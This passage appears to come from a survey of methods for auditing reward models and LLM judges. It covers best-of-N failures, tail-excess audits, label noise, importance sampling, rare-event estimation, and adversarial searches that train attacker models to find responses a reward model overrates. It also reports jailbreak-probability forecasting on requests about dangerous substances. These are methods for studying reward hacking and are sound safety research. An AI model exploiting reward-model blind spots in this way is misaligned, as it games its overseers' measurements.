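The same labels can make a model look reliable or unreliable, depending on how the auditor summarizes them. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied GPT-5 as a judge that scored responses from 0 to 100. The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses, whose stored reference scores served as gold labels.

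Across all responses, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. But choosing the response with the highest judge score gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have given.

The overall correlation of 0.47 was misleading because 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% of the variation in the judge's was between prompts. Some prompts had worse responses than others, and the judge could recognize this without being able to pick the best response to any one prompt. The correlation within prompts was only 0.27, and these figures imply that agreement within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the overall correlation.

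Ties made the problem worse. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in two-thirds of the pairs, so the final choice was often random. When Landesberg asked the judge to compare two responses directly, it achieved 61% of the possible improvement, up from 21% with separate scores on the same pairs. But 500 of these pairs were easy. In a best-of-4 test that accounted for the cost of every comparison, direct comparison did worse than separate scores.

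Easy cases can also inflate the figures. Adding a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and the share of possible improvement to 67%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the other responses. In a second test, all five judges showed a gap between overall and within-prompt correlation, but its practical importance varied. GPT-5.2 had an overall correlation of 0.87 and achieved 69% of the possible improvement, while Llama-3.3-70B had 0.31 and achieved 19%. In a small pilot with 24 prompts, where all the responses came from one model, the correlation was 0.70 but the improvement was only 2% of what was possible.

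*Time to REFLECT* (2026) also found that judges of research agents were less accurate when picking one good result from a set than when scoring it against a single alternative. Part of such a drop comes from having to make more comparisons correctly. A judge that gets each comparison right 90% of the time, independently, picks the best of five only 66% of the time.

These studies mostly concern weak ranking of ordinary responses. Average improvement is a better summary than overall correlation for best-of-N, but it can still hide a rare, severe error. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It tests whether changes such as typos or a different response format lower a reward model's confidence in the preferred response, comparing the same pairs before and after each change and controlling the false discovery rate across ten kinds of change. This method is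 sensitive to systematic weaknesses, but if a change reduced confidence from 1 to 0 on one pair in 1,000 and had no effect on the rest, the average would fall by only 0.001, and a test on 1,000 pairs would probably not detect it.

### The tail-excess audit

Gui and colleagues designed an audit that looks only at the highest scores. As before, Q(u) is the average true reward of responses at score quantile u. Their statistic, the tail excess, is the average true reward of the responses above quantile τ minus that of all responses:

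tail excess = 1/(1 − τ) × ∫ [Q(u) − average true reward] du, with u running from τ to 1.

A negative tail excess means that the highest-scoring responses are worse on average than randomly chosen ones. Like best-of-N, the statistic depends only on the order of the scores.

They tested the audit on PPE, a public dataset with 32 responses per prompt, generated by four language models. The five tasks cover mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Each task has about 500 prompts and a way to check correctness. Scoring the responses with 13 reward models gave 65 pairs of a task and a model. For each pair, they calculated the tail excess, which is the share of correct responses among the four highest-scoring responses to each prompt, minus the share among all 32, averaged over prompts.

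To avoid finding a defect and confirming it on the same data, they split the prompts into two halves. They computed the tail excess on the calibration half. If it was negative, they capped N at whichever of eight values from 1 to 32 gave the most correct responses on that half. Otherwise they kept N = 32. They measured the effect of the cap on the held-out half, then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

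Six of the 65 pairs had a negative tail excess, all of them on the programming task, MBPP+. The table shows these six.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess (points) | Best N | Held-out gain from the cap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 3.9 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
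| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |

A best N of 1 means that selecting with that reward model at any larger N did worse than taking a random response. After a correction for testing many pairs, the gains for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B were no longer statistically significant. Compared with best-of-32, the cap raised the share of correct responses by an average of 0.85 percentage points across all 65 pairs and 9.2 points across the six in the table. A softer selection rule, which gives higher-ranked responses a higher probability instead of always taking the top one, did about as well.

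The audit and ordinary ranking accuracy were both good predictors of where a cap would help. A cap produced a clear held-out gain in nine of the 130 halves. The tail excess separated these from the others with an AUC of 0.983, meaning that a randomly chosen half where the cap helped had a 98.3% chance of having a higher tail excess than one where it did not. Ranking accuracy had an AUC of 0.972. The difference was 0.012 (95% interval −0.003 to 0.042), so the experiment does not show that the tail excess is the better predictor.

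This is because all six reward models in the table ranked about half of the pairs correctly or fewer, so a standard accuracy test would have rejected them too. The audit would be most useful for a reward model that ranks well overall but fails at the highest scores. One of the simulations described earlier was such a case, but Gui and colleagues found none among these 65 pairs.

Whether a reward model failed also depended on which language model wrote the responses. On the programming task, Eurus-7B had a tail excess of +13.0 points on responses from Llama-3-8B and −12.7 on those from Claude 3 Haiku. The sign also varied between language models for the other five reward models in the table, so a reward model that passes an audit on one language model's responses may still fail on another's. The incorrect programs with the highest scores were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs.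 They were also more likely to include a description of the function, but less likely to include examples or tests.

The reward model's input format can also matter. In a separate experiment with 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, the Tulu-3 8B reward model had a tail excess of +5.4 points in the top 1% when given both the question and the answer. When given only the answer, presented as a user's message, it had a tail excess of −3.1 points, and the share of correct answers peaked at N = 4 and fell 6 points by N = 256. Replacing the question with a placeholder in the usual conversation format did not cause this failure, so the missing question alone cannot explain it.

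The audit can miss defects at the highest scores. With 32 responses per prompt, the top four cover an eighth of all scores, a band much too wide to isolate a defect in the top 0.1%. The audit also compares the top scores only with the average. If Q rises to 90% and then falls to 70% at the highest scores, while the overall average is 60%, the tail excess is positive and N stays at 32, even though a cap might help.

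### When the labels are wrong

All of these estimates assume correct labels, and when errors are rare, even a small rate of labeling mistakes can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the reward model overrates 0.1% of responses, and labelers catch all of these but also wrongly fail 2% of good responses. Among 10,000 responses, they flag about 210, of which 10 are real errors and about 200 are labeling mistakes, so about 95% of the flags are wrong.

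If the labelers' own error rates are known, an auditor can correct for them:

true error rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In this example the formula gives (2.1% − 2%) / (100% − 2%), or about 0.1%. But this result comes from a small difference between two larger numbers, each with its own sampling error. If the auditor estimates the false alarm rate from another 10,000 responses already known to be good, the corrected estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, four times the estimate itself.

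Repeat labeling works better if labelers make their mistakes independently. The auditor needs to send only the 210 flagged responses to a second labeler, who would confirm the 10 real errors and about 4 of the 200 false flags. A third labeler would probably remove those 4. But some good responses may look wrong to everyone. If every labeler would wrongly flag the same 0.4% of good responses, 40 false flags would remain however many labelers checked them.

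Rechecking the flagged responses does not find errors that the first labeler missed. If labelers catch only a share c of overrated responses, the bound from a clean audit rises from 3/n to 3/(cn). This share may be lowest for the errors that matter most, because the reward model was trained on judgments from people with similar weaknesses. In its most confident mistakes on a separate test, the reward model in the Anthropic study scored polished, misleading answers above honest admissions of ignorance.

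In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) found labeling errors of this kind in HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings. They looked for top-rated responses that, when shown to a language model as examples, made it worse at predicting other top-rated responses. They paired these with similar low-rated responses and asked another model whether both had the same flaw. It confirmed contradictory ratings in 18 of 70 pairs, compared with 4 of 70 in a random control. The flaws included invented citations and wrong dates. Song and colleagues suggest that raters may favor fluent, well-formatted answers even when those answers contain false information.

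People also disagree about ordinary responses. In the summarization study, labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Labelers checking for rare errors therefore need a narrower question than which response is better, such as whether a summary contains a false statement.

Exact checkers avoid many of these problems. They can run code against tests or compare final answers with known solutions for millions of responses. However, their mistakes are systematic. Incorrect code can pass incomplete tests, and a checker that requires a particular format will fail a correct answer written differently. Many of the qualities that reward models are supposed to measure, such as tact or helpfulness, have no exact checker.

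### Combining many model labels with a few human labels

A language model can label far more responses than people can, but its labels also need checking. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68% of chatbot comparisons. Agreement can be much higher on narrower questions. In a human audit reported in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GPT-4o's labels matched human judgment on 48 of 50 pairs (96%). But the exact binomial interval for the disagreement rate is 0.5% to 14%, so an audit this small cannot show that the labels are accurate enough for measuring rare errors.

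*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways to correct a model judge with a small set of human labels. One estimates the judge's catch rate and false alarm rate and applies a correction like the one above. The other, prediction-powered inference, corrects the judge's average error directly. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimator as

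estimate = λ × (average judge label on responses without human labels) + average of (human label − λ × judge label) on responses with human labels

where λ sets how much weight the judge gets. Suppose λ = 1 and the judge flags 3% of 100,000 responses. On a separate random sample of 1,000, the judge flags 3.2% and people flag 2%. The estimate is 3% − 1.2% = 1.8%. For any fixed λ, the estimator is unbiased even if the judge is biased, because the human sample measures the bias. A good choice of λ also ensures that the variance is no larger than with human labels alone.

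With a very large number of judge labels and the best λ, using the judge reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between judge and human labels. For rare errors, this correlation is low unless the judge has very few false alarms. If 0.1% of responses are overrated and the judge catches 80% of them with a false alarm rate of 1%, ρ is only 0.24 and the variance falls by 6%. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise ρ to 0.84 and cut the variance by 71%.

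At this rate, a human sample of 500 random labels would probably contain no errors. A sample with no errors can be used to find the judge's false alarms but not the errors the judge missed. The estimator is still unbiased over many audits, but the usual confidence interval, which relies on a normal approximation, can be much too narrow in any one of them.

Most work on these methods also assumes that the auditor fixes the sampling plan in advance, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out. But an auditor may want to choose each new response based on earlier labels, or stop as soon as the answer is clear. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that remain valid in both cases. They are valid because the auditor chooses responses at random with known probabilities;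 the judges' accuracy affects only how many human labels the audit needs. The intervals remained valid in tests with biased judges, judges whose errors had a correlation of about 0.82, and judges that all failed together on about 8% of cases. They also remained valid in separate tests with targets of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 human labels, where the relative saving in labels was larger at the smaller targets.

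When errors are as rare as 1 in 10,000, a judge with many false alarms adds little if it only supplies extra labels. It can help more if it is used to pick out suspicious responses for humans to label, provided the estimate corrects for each response's probability of being chosen.

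## Importance sampling and extrapolation for errors too rare to sample

Labeling mostly suspicious responses finds more errors per label, but the estimate then has to correct for how the auditor chose the responses. Importance sampling makes this correction by weighting the labeled responses. Extrapolation instead fits a curve to the largest values in a sample and extends it to rarer values.

### How importance sampling works

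Let p(y) be the probability of response y under the base policy, and let e(y) be 1 if the reward model overrates y and 0 otherwise. The error rate P is the sum of p(y) × e(y) over all responses. The auditor draws responses from a different distribution q, called the proposal. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) gives

P = Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × e(y)

The ratio w(y) = p(y)/q(y) is the response's weight. The estimate from n labels is the total weight of the responses that turn out to be errors, divided by n. It is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every error that the base policy can. Its variance is

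variance = (1/n) × [average of w² × e under the proposal − P²]

Random sampling is the special case in which the proposal is the base policy and every weight is 1. With n labels and a true error rate of P, the relative standard error is then about 1/√(nP). If P is 1 in 100,000, reducing the relative standard error to 10% takes about 10 million labels.

Now suppose that 10% of the proposal's responses are errors and that these errors all have the same weight, which must be 0.0001. The relative variance is (1/0.1 − 1)/n = 9/n, so 900 labels give the same precision. The auditor finds about 100 errors in either case, but needs far fewer draws when sampling from the proposal.

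The estimate can be too low if the proposal rarely produces some kinds of error. Suppose the errors considered so far in this example are all responses with invented citations, which the auditor built the proposal to produce. Suppose the reward model also overrates a kind of flattery that makes up another 1 in 100,000 of the base policy's responses, but only 1 in a million of the proposal's. The true error rate is then 2 in 100,000. A sample of 900 from the proposal has a 99.9% chance of containing none of this flattery, in which case the estimate is about 1 in 100,000, half the true rate. The 95% interval computed from that sample runs from about 0.8 to 1.2 in 100,000, and nothing in the sample indicates that the flattery errors are missing.

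The estimator is still unbiased, because about one audit in 1,100 does include the flattery. That response has a weight of 10, so the estimate rises to about 1.1%, more than 500 times the true rate. Over all possible audits, the standard error is about 17 times the true rate, but the standard error calculated from almost any one audit would be about a tenth of that audit's estimate.

Drawing half of the responses from the base policy caps every weight at 2 and prevents these jumps. It doesn't make the flattery easier to find, since 450 random responses would almost certainly contain none. But with those responses, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.67% on the share of responses with errors that the proposal misses. This limit is more than 300 times the true rate.

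The same problem arises when a model judge picks out the suspicious responses. The judge in the earlier example flags 80% of the overrated responses, which make up 0.1% of all responses, and 1% of the rest. If an auditor has people label 500 flagged and 500 unflagged responses, about 37 of the flagged ones will turn out to be errors, whereas 1,000 random responses would contain about one. But there is a 90% chance that the unflagged sample contains none of the errors the judge missed, in which case the estimated error rate is about 0.08% instead of 0.1%.

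### Steering by proxy reward

The natural proposal for finding reward model errors is the base policy reweighted by the exponential of proxy reward:

q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/T) / Z

Here r(y) is the proxy reward, T sets how strongly the proposal favors high scores, and Z is the average of exp(r/T) under the base policy. The proposal is the policy that KL-penalized reinforcement learning would reach with β = T, so it favors the same responses an optimizer would.

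Each response's weight is Z × exp(−r/T), which falls exponentially as the score rises. Suppose scores under the base policy are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and T is 0.25. The proposal's scores are then Gaussian with mean 4. Half of its responses score above 4, compared with about 1 in 32,000 from the base policy. An error with a score of 4 has a weight of about 0.0003, but one with a score of 0 has a weight of about 3,000. If errors were equally common at every score, these unequal weights would mean the proposal needed about 9 million times as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision.

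Counting only errors above a score cutoff removes the largest weights, but the proposal then reduces computation but not labeling. Suppose 1% of the responses that score above 4 are bad. Finding 100 bad ones by random sampling requires generating and scoring more than 300 million responses, but only the 10,000 or so above the cutoff need labels. The reweighted proposal reaches the same precision with about 55,000 responses, of which about 28,000 need labels. It needs more labels because its weights are unequal. To reduce labeling, a proposal must favor errors over other high-scoring responses, which requires a second signal, such as a judge's verdict.

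The constant Z is also hard to estimate, because a few of the highest scores dominate the average of exp(r/T). Estimating Z to within 10% takes about 100R samples from the base policy, where R is the average of exp(2r/T) divided by the square of the average of exp(r/T). For Gaussian scores, R is about 55 when the standard deviation is 2T, 8,100 at 3T and 9 million at 4T. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) derives a bound on regret that multiplies the reward model's root-mean-square error by the square root of R. Strong exponential reweighting therefore makes an error rate harder to estimate and weakens the guarantee on the resulting policy.

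### Estimators built for language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) is an early test of such methods. Each method estimated the probability that a random input would make a small language model rank a particular token as the most likely next one. The models had one, two or four layers, and the inputs came from eight artificial distributions that chose each token independently. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, as estimated from about 4.3 billion random samples. These reference values are rough at the low end, because a token with a probability of 1 in a billion would be expected to appear as the top prediction only about four times in that many samples. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

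Two of the methods were importance samplers. One raised the probability of each input token according to its average effect on the target's score, treating positions separately. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time, and could find combinations of tokens that raised the score only when they appeared together.

The other two methods extrapolated from the model's internal activations and did not need to find any input that produced the target. The simpler one fitted a Gaussian curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The second split each final activation vector into two uncorrelated parts, assumed the parts were independent, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

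Both importance samplers beat the elaborate extrapolation method, which beat the Gaussian fit. The Gaussian fit was barely better than giving the same best guess for every token. The sampler that treated positions separately did better on smaller models, and the one that used a random walk did better on larger ones. Wu and Hilton still see a role for extrapolation when it is infeasible to find inputs that produce the rare output. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

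Wu and Hilton's measure of accuracy penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates. The loss is R − ln R − 1, where R is the true probability divided by the estimate. It is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which a sampler returns whenever it finds no hit, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that a real auditor would not have those probabilities. They propose a family of losses that stay finite at zero and let the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Each is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting one's best estimate minimizes the expected loss.

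Parulekar and Liu also tested multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 10% of samples pass a first threshold, 10% of those pass a higher one, and so on for six stages, the final event has a probability of 1 in a million. At each stage the method discards samples below the threshold, copies the rest and varies the copies. They applied it to activation vectors instead of texts. The variations follow a distribution fitted to real activations, so any error in the fit biases the estimate.

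When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method of recombining activations could do better because it tended to overestimate. The best estimator therefore depends on whether the auditor worries more about missing a danger or raising a false alarm.

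Later work estimated the probability of whole responses to a fixed prompt, which is closer to the problem of auditing a reward model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts many responses and pauses them at regular checkpoints to redistribute effort. At each checkpoint, it groups the unfinished responses by features that may predict the rare event, then resamples them so that each group has about the same number. Suppose 5 of 1,000 responses, each with a weight of 0.001, are in a promising group. If the method replaces them with 100 copies, each copy gets a weight of 0.00005, so the group's total weight stays at 0.005. Because the total weight is preserved and the ordinary model continues every copy, the estimate is unbiased even if the grouping is useless, although a poor grouping increases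 its variance.

The main test used a small story-writing model and a classifier that scored how toxic each story was. For one prompt, the estimated probability of a very toxic story was 1.24 in 100,000, based on about a million random samples. Liu and colleagues then ran each method 40 times, with 14,336 samples per run. The table shows the results, and its last row gives the values expected from random sampling. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo and LMTailRisk are earlier methods that learn a proposal.

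| Method | Mean estimate (per 100,000) | Standard deviation across runs | Runs with no hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by model activations, then toxicity | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by toxicity only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% |
| LMTailRisk | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% |
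| Random sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% |

Only the version that began with the model's activations had a smaller standard deviation than random sampling, and it was about as precise as random sampling with twice as many samples. The other methods found toxic stories in most runs, except with random groups, but their estimates varied more. The activations may have helped because a toxicity score early in a story is a poor predictor of how the story will end. The reference value comes from only about 13 toxic stories and has a standard error of 28%, so its small differences from the best averages mean little.

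Liu and colleagues also ran jailbreak tests, which ask a model for harmful content, on Llama-3.1-8B. With 1,024 samples per run, their average estimates differed from the reference values by 14% to 26% in three categories. In two of these, the harmful response had a probability of 3% to 4%. Simple random sampling would have given a standard error of 16% to 19% of that probability, so the method's advantage in those two categories is doubtful.

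Another of their experiments gives a real example of a missed error region. They ran each method to estimate how often a story's toxicity score reached 5, then reused the samples for a threshold of 3. The true probability rose from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Estimates from the two learned proposals were within 8% of the true value at the original threshold but about 60% too low at the new one, because the proposals had concentrated on the most toxic stories. Estimates from the weighted ensembles that began with activations were within about 2%. An auditor who later widens the definition of an overrated response would face the same problem.

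*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses path sampling, a method from computational chemistry, to draw from the exponentially reweighted distribution. The method cuts a finished text at a random token, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that eventually produces texts in the right proportions. Dorman and colleagues ran this at ten strengths of reweighting in each direction, then treated all the samples, together with some ordinary ones, as a single mixture, which let them solve for all the unknown constants like Z at once. Including ordinary samples also caps the weights, as in the citation example.

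Dorman and colleagues estimated how often another small story-writing model produced text that was very hard to read, according to a standard readability formula. With about 400 million generated tokens, path sampling could estimate probability densities orders of magnitude lower than random sampling could with a similar number. In the far tail, however, running the chains twice as long changed some estimates by nearly 100%. They conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. Many of the extreme texts were long repetitions of a syllable, to which the model nonetheless assigned high probability.

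None of these studies estimated reward model error. They tested the methods on properties of model outputs that a program could check with very little computation: a particular token, a toxicity score, a jailbreak grade or a readability formula. A reward model's score can define the rare event, but the methods then estimate the probability of a high score, not the probability that a high score is wrong. Identifying which candidate responses are overrated requires a true label for each one. When the target itself takes a lot of computation, Dorman and colleagues suggest steering with a measure that takes less.

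One way to estimate the error rate is to multiply the probability that a response scores above the cutoff by the share of those responses that are bad. A rare-event sampler can estimate the probability without labels. People can then label a sample of the high-scoring responses, drawn in proportion to their weights. If the probability is 1 in 100,000 and 30 of 300 labeled responses are bad, the estimated error rate is 1 in a million. The labels alone contribute a relative standard error of 17% if they are independent. But copied responses share their openings, so 300 of them may provide much less information than 300 separate ones.

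### Extrapolating from the largest values

Extrapolation can be used even when the error never appears in the sample, but it assumes that the tail continues in the same way beyond the sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a few hundred prompts and measured the probability that each would lead a model to produce a specified harmful output. Even prompts that the model almost always refused had some small probability of producing that output. They extrapolated from these measurements to predict the highest probability among tens of thousands of prompts.

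Their method relies on extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. It transforms each probability p into −ln(−ln p), takes the ten highest results, and fits a straight line relating each one to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. A straight line implies that −ln p for the worst prompt in n falls as a power of n. For example, if −ln p is 20 for the worst prompt in 100 and 15 for the worst in 1,000, it falls by a quarter with each tenfold increase in n. The forecast for the worst prompt in 100,000 is then 8.4, which is a probability of about 1 in 4,600, compared with about 1 in 3 million for the worst prompt in 1,000.

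Jones and colleagues tested this on four versions of Claude, using requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the ten most extreme, was too low 72% of the time.

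The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts from the same distribution as the prompts being forecast, extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most, and did not study what happens when users change their behavior.

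For a reward model, the corresponding quantity is the probability that the base policy produces an overrated response to a given prompt. Forecasting the highest of these probabilities would help when errors are concentrated on a few prompts. But Jones and colleagues could usually get the probability of a fixed output directly from the model. In a smaller test that required sampling, they generated 100 to 500 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a keyword. Even 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts would take 100,000 human labels.

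An auditor could also extrapolate the size of overstatements from a labeled sample, but this fails if the largest errors have a different cause from the errors in the sample. Suppose ordinary overstatements are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a particular phrase that appears in 1 of 100,000 responses adds 20 points. A sample of 1,000 responses will almost certainly contain only ordinary errors. Extrapolating from them gives about 4.8 points for the overstatement exceeded once in a million responses, but the true value is more than 20.

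### What the tail of the scores can show

Scores are much easier to collect than true labels, so several researchers have looked for signs of problems in the tail of the scores alone. A common tool is the Hill estimator, which divides each of the K highest values by the (K+1)th highest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. For a heavy tail in which the probability of exceeding x falls as 1/x^a, the estimate approaches 1/a and should be stable over a range of K.

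Kwa and colleagues applied the Hill estimator, and plots comparing the scores with Gaussian and exponential distributions, to two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens each, and used Starling to score another 16,000 shorter texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked roughly Gaussian, as did Starling's on the written texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. One outlier suggested a heavy tail, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 at the highest scores but fluctuated at lower ones. Kwa and colleagues also ran a gradient-based token search, because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail.

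A Hill estimate of 0.20 does not establish that a tail is heavy. Applied to the top 1% of values from an exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed, the estimator gives about 0.18. Adding five points to every value would roughly halve this estimate without changing the tail's shape. This is a problem for reward models because the zero point of their scores is arbitrary.

Tail estimates also need a lot of data. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) tested them on toxicity scores, not reward models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise its tail index, another measure of how heavy a tail is, by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. A standard test of fit had not revealed the problem in the pilot data. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 takes at least 1,570 values above the threshold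 for each model, or about 31,000 prompts if 5% of values are above the threshold.

Zhou's scores also gave tail indices of 0.9 to 1.2, which would normally indicate a very heavy tail, but the scores ran from 0 to 1, and bounded scores cannot have a heavy tail. After a transformation removed the bounds, the indices ranged from about −0.18 to 0, which indicates a light tail.

Hsu and colleagues avoid the problem of bounded scores by measuring how concentrated responses are near the maximum score. They rescale scores to run from 0 to 1 and assume that the probability of scoring within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). If κ is 0.1, only 1 in 10 billion responses scores within 0.1 of the maximum, while if κ is 2, about a third do. They call a large κ a heavy tail, but it means that many responses score near the maximum, whereas Kwa and colleagues looked for rare, extreme values.

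Hsu and colleagues estimated κ for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt. The estimates varied widely between prompts, so pooling prompts can hide large differences. They use each prompt's estimate to decide how strongly to favor high scores, and in their tests this generally worked better than using the same rule for every prompt. But the estimates are noisy, especially with fewer than 50 responses per prompt.

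Even a perfect measurement of the scores would not reveal the errors. Suppose true reward is 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones, and the scores are Gaussian. The responses in the top 0.01% of scores could be all correct or all incorrect without changing the histogram of scores, but best-of-N with a large N would succeed in the first case and fail in the second.

Kwa and colleagues argue that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors. The inference holds if true reward is bounded, because the error then differs from the score by a limited amount. It also holds if error is independent of true reward, because a heavy-tailed error would then give the scores a heavy tail. They acknowledge that scores could be light-tailed even when true reward and error are both heavy-tailed, but they do not expect this in practice.

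A reward model's errors could easily have a heavy tail even when its scores do not, if some responses do enormous harm. Suppose a few responses have a true reward of −1,000 because they contain dangerous advice, and the reward model gives them an ordinary score of 1. The model overstates the reward of each by 1,001, but the distribution of scores doesn't show this. The scores could also have a heavy tail when the errors do not, because the tail could come entirely from a few exceptionally good responses.

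A heavy tail of scores would still matter for reinforcement learning, because the low-KL policies of Kwa and colleagues depend on one, but there is little sign of one in the available measurements. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined 5,000 scores from a Skywork reward model for each of two partial solutions to a mathematics problem and found upper tails close to a truncated Gaussian.

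To learn whether the highest scores are trustworthy, an auditor has to look at the scores of good and bad responses separately. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) did this with six highly ranked reward models, using a dataset with 10,000 responses to each problem. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the means and variances suggested that incorrect ones might outnumber them among the highest scores. If they do, best-of-N returns mostly incorrect responses as N grows, as in the earlier example of errors with unequal spreads. Gui and colleagues point out that on tasks with an exact checker, an auditor can directly estimate the ratio of correct to incorrect responses at the top of the score range.

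## Adversarial search for responses the reward model overrates

An adversarial search looks for responses with high proxy reward and low true reward. Auditors can train a model, edit a text or choose tokens one at a time until they reach a response that the base policy would almost never write. Each confirmed find proves that an error exists, and gold labels can show how large it is. But the search selects responses that the reward model seems to overrate, so its success rate doesn't measure how common such errors are among ordinary responses.

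### Substitutes for the missing label

People cannot label every response a search tries. Search methods therefore use the proxy reward and an easily computed substitute for human labels to guide the search, and people or a stronger model check only the responses it finds.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model as the substitute. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write responses that the target reward model scores high and the second one scores low. The attacking policy's reward for response y to prompt x is

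R₁(x, y) − λ × R₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x), and R₁(x, y) − C otherwise

R₁ and R₂ are the scores from the target and the second model, each rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold T(x) is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the prompt, and C is a penalty that makes falling below the threshold always worse than passing it. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so the policy gains much more from lowering R₂ than from raising R₁ by the same amount. Afterward they keep only responses that pass the threshold and have an unusually large value of R₁ − λR₂. In a test with a simulated true reward, the full method succeeded on 93% of prompts. The rate fell to 73% without the final filter, 16% with equal weights on the two models and zero without the threshold.

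REFORM, which Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, introduced, relies on where the text comes from. They train a language model on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write bad responses. At each step, the method takes this model's most probable next tokens and chooses the one with the highest value of

proxy reward of the response so far + α × log-probability of the token

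The second term keeps the text fluent. The search should produce a bad response with a high score. A similar search that starts from a normally trained model and minimizes the score produces good responses that the reward model underrates. The reward model was trained on complete responses, but both searches use it to score unfinished ones, so its scores are only an approximate guide.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train an attacker and a detector against each other. The detector, called the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that a response is genuinely good. The attacker, called the Hacker, is a language model that maximizes

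proxy reward + λ × log(Auditor's probability) − β × KL(Hacker ‖ base policy)

The Auditor is trained on human-preferred responses and suspicious Hacker outputs. A Hacker output counts as suspicious if it outscores the preferred response but its activations differ from those of the rejected response in an unusual direction. As the Auditor improves, the Hacker has to find exploits that the Auditor does not yet detect. The KL term keeps the Hacker's outputs close to plausible text. Adv-RM's stated reward has no such constraint.

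Every substitute misses some kinds of error. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss a bad response that all of its reward models rate highly. REFORM's reversed model probably writes mostly the kinds of bad response that the preference data already contains. Beigi and colleagues warn that their method may miss failures caused by flaws in the preference data.

### How many finds were real errors

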